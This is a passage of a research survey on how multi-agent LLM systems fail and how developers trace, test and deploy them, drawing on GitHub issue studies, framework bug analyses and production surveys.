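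Suppose one sales run goes from researcher to writer to editor, and another adds a rewrite and a second check. The runs share two of the three distinct links between agents, for a score of 0.67, but only two of the four calls match in order, for a score of 0.5. MAESTRO's averages were 0.86 for links and 0.65 for order. The same pairs of agents usually communicated from run to run, but step 5 in one run often did not correspond to step 5 in the next. An AutoGen team with a fixed rotation scored 1.0 on both measures, which makes its runs easier to compare, although the text of the messages can still differ.

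Replay offers a better comparison because both versions start from the same point. Chen and colleagues let a judge rerun the system from a suspected step to check whether that step caused the failure. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven runs out of 220.

Restoring the same point can be hard because a saved copy can omit state that affects what happens next. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a test environment at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a model. Although the saved copies were identical, the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when the failure rate was 20%. The copies didn't include the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls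 failed. Saving that position removed every difference.

Comparing the five restored copies or checking the final results would not have revealed the problem, because the copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases and the final results were the same throughout. A LangGraph checkpoint could have a similar gap, since it saves only the graph's state. Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model, and the developer then has to compare several continuations with and without the change.

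A single rerun is weak evidence that a fix works. At the 68% recurrence rate that Luan and colleagues found, a useless fix could appear to work in up to 32% of reruns. If the reruns are independent, it would appear to work three times in a row at most about 3% of the time.

Running code can also improve a judge's verdict. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges on failed software tasks. The best one, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox for running tests, reached an agreement of 0.833 with human labels, compared with 0.929 among the human annotators. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task when the agent was at fault.

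### The cost and privacy of full logs

Storing exact prompts takes much more space than storing messages. In the AutoGen example, the group chat's 40 messages total 8,000 tokens, but the copies of them in its prompts total 156,000. A program can save space by storing each message once and listing which messages went into each prompt, if it keeps every version of each message. Recording also slows a system down. MAESTRO warns of this overhead but doesn't measure it, and suggests recording only a sample of runs, which would miss most rare failures.

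Reading the logs needn't be expensive. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE analysed 1,228 runs for about $1.90 in total.

Privacy is harder to manage, because a full trace of the sales team contains the company's figures, and a customer-service trace may contain names, addresses and account details. Removing sensitive text before storage reduces the risk, but a filter that strips regional figures from the researcher's note could also strip the words "excluding the North". A developer can instead keep full prompts in a separate store with restricted access and delete them after a few weeks, but the company may not discover a silent failure such as the false growth rate until after the prompts have been deleted.

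## Reports from developers and deployed systems

Methods for tracing a failure help only once somebody knows that a run has failed. In ordinary use, that person is usually a developer, who may report the problem on GitHub. Most open-source frameworks keep their code there, along with a public list of issues (bug reports, questions and requests). Researchers have read thousands of these issues to learn which problems people run into outside experiments. They have also examined how developers test their agents and asked companies how they run them.

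### Problems between agents

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) draws on 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects, including CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL but not LangGraph. A language model selected 2,335 that seemed to concern several agents working together, and the researchers kept 944 after checking these by hand.

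Orchestration and execution is the largest category, at 22.0%. It covers failed handoffs, agents that run in the wrong order, and runs that stop too early or never stop. Memory and shared state account for 14.7%, requests for new features for 13.2% and tools for 9.2%. Communication accounts for only 2.6%, but the researchers count 62 issues about handoffs and coordination as orchestration, and 42 about lost shared context as memory. Those 104 issues make up 11% of the collection, and many probably left an agent without something it needed.

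In some of the issues, users describe agent teams that looped or produced wrong results. In issue 864 of the PraisonAI framework, a user ran several agents in parallel and expected a final step to combine their results. Instead, the tasks kept repeating, the final step never ran and the process never finished. In issue 289 of the same project, agents kept using the address example.com instead of the one the user had specified. A user of Google's Agent Development Kit reported in issue 1153 that the framework merged the results of parallel agents incorrectly, so some agents' contributions were missing from the final state. A run can end normally despite this error.

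The 944 issues are probably only a fraction of the relevant ones. They make up 4% of the full collection, but when two of the researchers read a random sample of 500 issues, they judged that 102, or 20%, concerned several agents. Three projects (Google's kit, Agno and Flowise) supply 38% of the 944, while CrewAI supplies 77 issues and CAMEL 14, so the percentages don't describe any one framework.

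### Crashes and wrong results

Two studies of framework bugs differ on how visible those bugs are. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, gathered 5,669 bug reports and examined a sample of 250 from each of AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain and LangGraph. The framework behaved unexpectedly in 76.0% of the sample and crashed in only 5.5%. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, examined 409 bugs from the same four frameworks and a fifth, SmolAgents, and classified 54% as "crash or error".

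Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies define a crash. Zhang and colleagues count any bug that makes the framework raise an error, while Zhu and colleagues count only bugs that make a program fail to start, stop unexpectedly or lose the ability to do its main job. A bug that makes one tool call raise an error while the program carries on could therefore be a crash in the first study and wrong behaviour in the second. The samples also differ, because Zhang and colleagues included only bugs that developers had fixed, and a bug that produces an error message is easier to find and fix. Zhu and colleagues also included open reports and users' configuration mistakes.

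Zhu and colleagues conclude that framework bugs often cause silent failures. That is plausible, but the 76% figure doesn't measure silent failures. It includes missing outputs that a user would notice at once, and every report in the sample exists because somebody noticed a problem.

Several of the fixed bugs do show how a framework can mislead a developer without stopping:

- An AutoGen log of model calls left out the tools that the model had available, so a developer reading the trace couldn't tell whether the model had ignored a tool or never had it.
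- CrewAI's planning feature called gpt-4o-mini even when the crew used another company's models. Developers without an OpenAI key got an authentication error. Those who had one could have used plans from a model they hadn't chosen.
- A SmolAgents manager returned its answer before it had collected the results of all its parallel subtasks.
- Another SmolAgents manager failed to delegate because its built-in prompt called an argument "request" when the correct name was "task".

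Zhang and colleagues attribute 52% of the bugs to ordinary programming mistakes, such as an unhandled case. Mismatches between the framework and a model caused another 11.7%, mishandled context 5.9% and faulty orchestration 3.9%. Rehman and colleagues put orchestration at 22.0% of the multi-agent issues, but they classified what users experienced, while Zhang and colleagues classified causes in a framework's code. For example, a user whose second agent never runs has an orchestration problem even if the cause is an ordinary coding mistake.

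Hangs made up only 1.7% of the sample that Zhu and colleagues compared, but they were frequent in CrewAI's reports. Zhu and colleagues link the hangs to hierarchical delegation, in which agents can repeat their coordination or wait for each other. The manager that couldn't find its coworkers and kept asking until the run timed out fits that description.

### Loops, tools and versions

Developers also discuss problems that never become bug reports. For *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that annotated 95 failed runs, collected 8,710 discussions from 1,575 agent projects on GitHub. They used a language model to summarize each discussion in one sentence, then sorted the summaries.

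| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Connecting to tools and outside services | 25.6% |
| Conflicts between versions | 23.5% |
| Tasks that don't end properly | 21.6% |
| Memory and slow responses | 16.0% |
| Redundant messages between agents | 9.9% |

The paper's introduction gives some different figures, including 14% for tools and 25.6% for tasks that don't end. The figures in the results section are more reliable because they fit the researchers' statement that faulty control logic causes just over a third of the failures.

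In about 8% of cases, an agent or tool kept calling itself or another until it reached an iteration limit. Most of these loops were between an agent and its tools. Redundant messages usually came from agents that answered the same message twice or kept sending irrelevant context after the task was finished, much as CAMEL's early agents kept saying goodbye. Neither category shows how much money the loops cost. Upsonic's $1,434 day and CAMEL's 11-day run, which Rasheed and colleagues documented, were benchmark failures, not incidents in deployed systems.

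In some frameworks, memory problems led to fragmented answers once a conversation passed 20 turns. When several threads used the same index at once, one could overwrite another's place in it. Some frameworks also kept temporary records only in RAM, so a restart erased the whole history.

Version conflicts are common because an agent program combines many libraries that change quickly. Many builds broke when LangChain moved to a new version of Pydantic, a library that checks data types. CrewAI requires exact versions of some underlying libraries, which can clash with the versions another framework needs. Among the quarter of projects with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), 96% combined at least two agent-related frameworks.

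Developers can see when an installation fails, but if an upgrade changes a prompt or a default model, they would detect the effect only by testing the agents' work.

### What developers test

Few projects have such tests. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, extracted the automated tests from 39 frameworks and 439 applications built on such frameworks. They read a sample of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests and recorded what each one checked.

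| Part under test | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, parsers, databases and similar components | 30% | 39% |
| The language model | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | About 1% | About 1% |

In a sample of this size, 1% is about four tests. Tests of groups of agents were also rare. Developers have good reason to concentrate on tools and parsers, which should always give the same output for the same input. A model's wording varies between runs, so a test that expects an exact sentence would fail at random.

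Nearly all the tests use methods that predate language models. Hasan and colleagues found ten recurring methods, only two of which are specific to language models. One, setting the model's temperature to zero to reduce variation, appeared in fewer than 1% of tests. The other, DeepEval, has a second model judge the output against written criteria. It appeared in 1.1% of application tests and no framework tests.

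An older method, checking only that an output contains an expected item, would be enough for the sales team. About a fifth of application tests work this way. A developer could give the writer a note that excludes the North, run the writer ten times and check that every draft mentions the North. If a new default model started to drop the exclusion, the test would fail on the first day.

Developers may neglect prompts less than these figures suggest, because Hasan and colleagues counted only unit tests, and some teams evaluate prompts in other ways. But the figures also make testing look more common than it is, because the last step of selection kept only applications with at least two Python test files, which removed 62% of the 1,144 active applications remaining.

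### Agents in production

Companies seldom publish how their agents work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

These systems had little autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. In one system that prepares requests for insurance approval, the agent always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task, but not whether to do it or in what order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, using a sandbox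 and automated checks before any change reached the real system.

The teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One agent that investigates outages has no permission to change anything, so it writes bug reports for engineers. In another team, an engineer carries out the agent's recommendations.

The study's survey and interviews differ on how much companies rely on frameworks. In the survey, 61% used one, most often LangChain or LangGraph (25%). But 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own code to call the models directly, and two teams had moved away from frameworks such as CrewAI. The teams said that their own code fitted company systems better, that the basic agent loop is simple to write, and that security policies banned some outside libraries. Pan and colleagues infer that teams move to their own code as their systems mature. The interviews support that, but the researchers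 chose the two samples differently. They started the interviews with large technology companies in their professional network, which have the engineers to build such code, and distributed the survey through a summit, an online course and social media.

Developers mostly rely on people to check agents' outputs. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation, and they could choose several methods. Of these, 74% used human review, 52% used a language model as judge and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers, and used live comparisons and feedback from users instead. Good feedback can take a long time to arrive. The team with the insurance agent learned of some mistakes only when an approval was delayed or money was lost.

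New models didn't always help. One team kept old models running beside newer ones because its prompts and tests depended on the old models' behaviour. Reliability, robustness and scalability were together the main concern for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance.

The interviews and survey took place between April and November 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so agents may now take more steps before a person intervenes. The study also covers agents of every kind and doesn't separate teams with a manager from single agents, so its evidence for fixed workflows is stronger than its evidence about hierarchies.

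### Security flaws that applications inherit

A flaw in a framework can expose every agent built on it. If LangGraph's code for loading checkpoints had a security flaw, for example, every application that resumed saved runs with the affected version could be vulnerable, even if its prompts were careful and its agents had few tools. By July 2025, 33,400 GitHub repositories depended on LangGraph and 17,200 on CrewAI, according to Wang and colleagues. The consequences could be serious, since 69% of the deployed agents in a survey by Pan and colleagues retrieved confidential data.

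Studies of reported issues are a poor guide to how often security flaws occur. Rehman and colleagues put 0.3% of the issues they classified, or about three, under security, and Zhu and colleagues excluded security advisories that described no observed failure. Many projects also ask people to report vulnerabilities privately, then publish an advisory once a fix is ready. Developers therefore need to follow advisories for a framework and its dependencies, including storage components, as well as the public list of issues.

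Version conflicts can delay the fix. If the patched release of one framework needs a newer version of a library than another framework in the same program accepts, the developer has to resolve the conflict first or keep running the vulnerable release.

### Failures that nobody reports

The number of GitHub issues depends on how people use a project as well as how often it fails. The first two columns below come from Wang and colleagues and date from July 2025. The last column, from Zhu and colleagues, counts all issues up to March 2026, before any filtering.

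| Framework | Stars | Repositories that depend on it | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 119,000 | 272,000 | 9,019 |
| MetaGPT | 59,200 | 119 | 907 |
| AutoGen | 51,400 | 3,900 | 2,942 |
| CrewAI | 40,000 | 17,200 | 1,770 |
| LangGraph | 20,600 | 33,400 | 1,184 |

AutoGen has about 75 issues for every 100 repositories that depend on it, and LangGraph has fewer than four. This ratio is not a failure rate, because AutoGen's users may report more problems, and many may have tried it without publishing a program that depends on it. Stars are no better as a measure of use. Zhu and colleagues chose their five frameworks by stars, and so included MetaGPT, which has only 119 dependent repositories. Company systems with private code don't appear in these counts.

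Surveys of agents in production have the opposite problem, because they leave out teams that gave up on their agents. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that company policies affected who could take part in their survey and that respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. Paid recruitment reaches other people, but their experience may be hard to verify. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a survey of people who build software-engineering agents, recruited 55 of its 80 valid respondents through Prolific. It excluded nine other responses that gave too little evidence that the person had built such an agent.

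Silent failures are largely missing from both kinds of source, because people report only the failures they notice. Human review, the most common safeguard in the production survey, would catch the false 4% in the sales report only if the reviewer compared it with the sales data.
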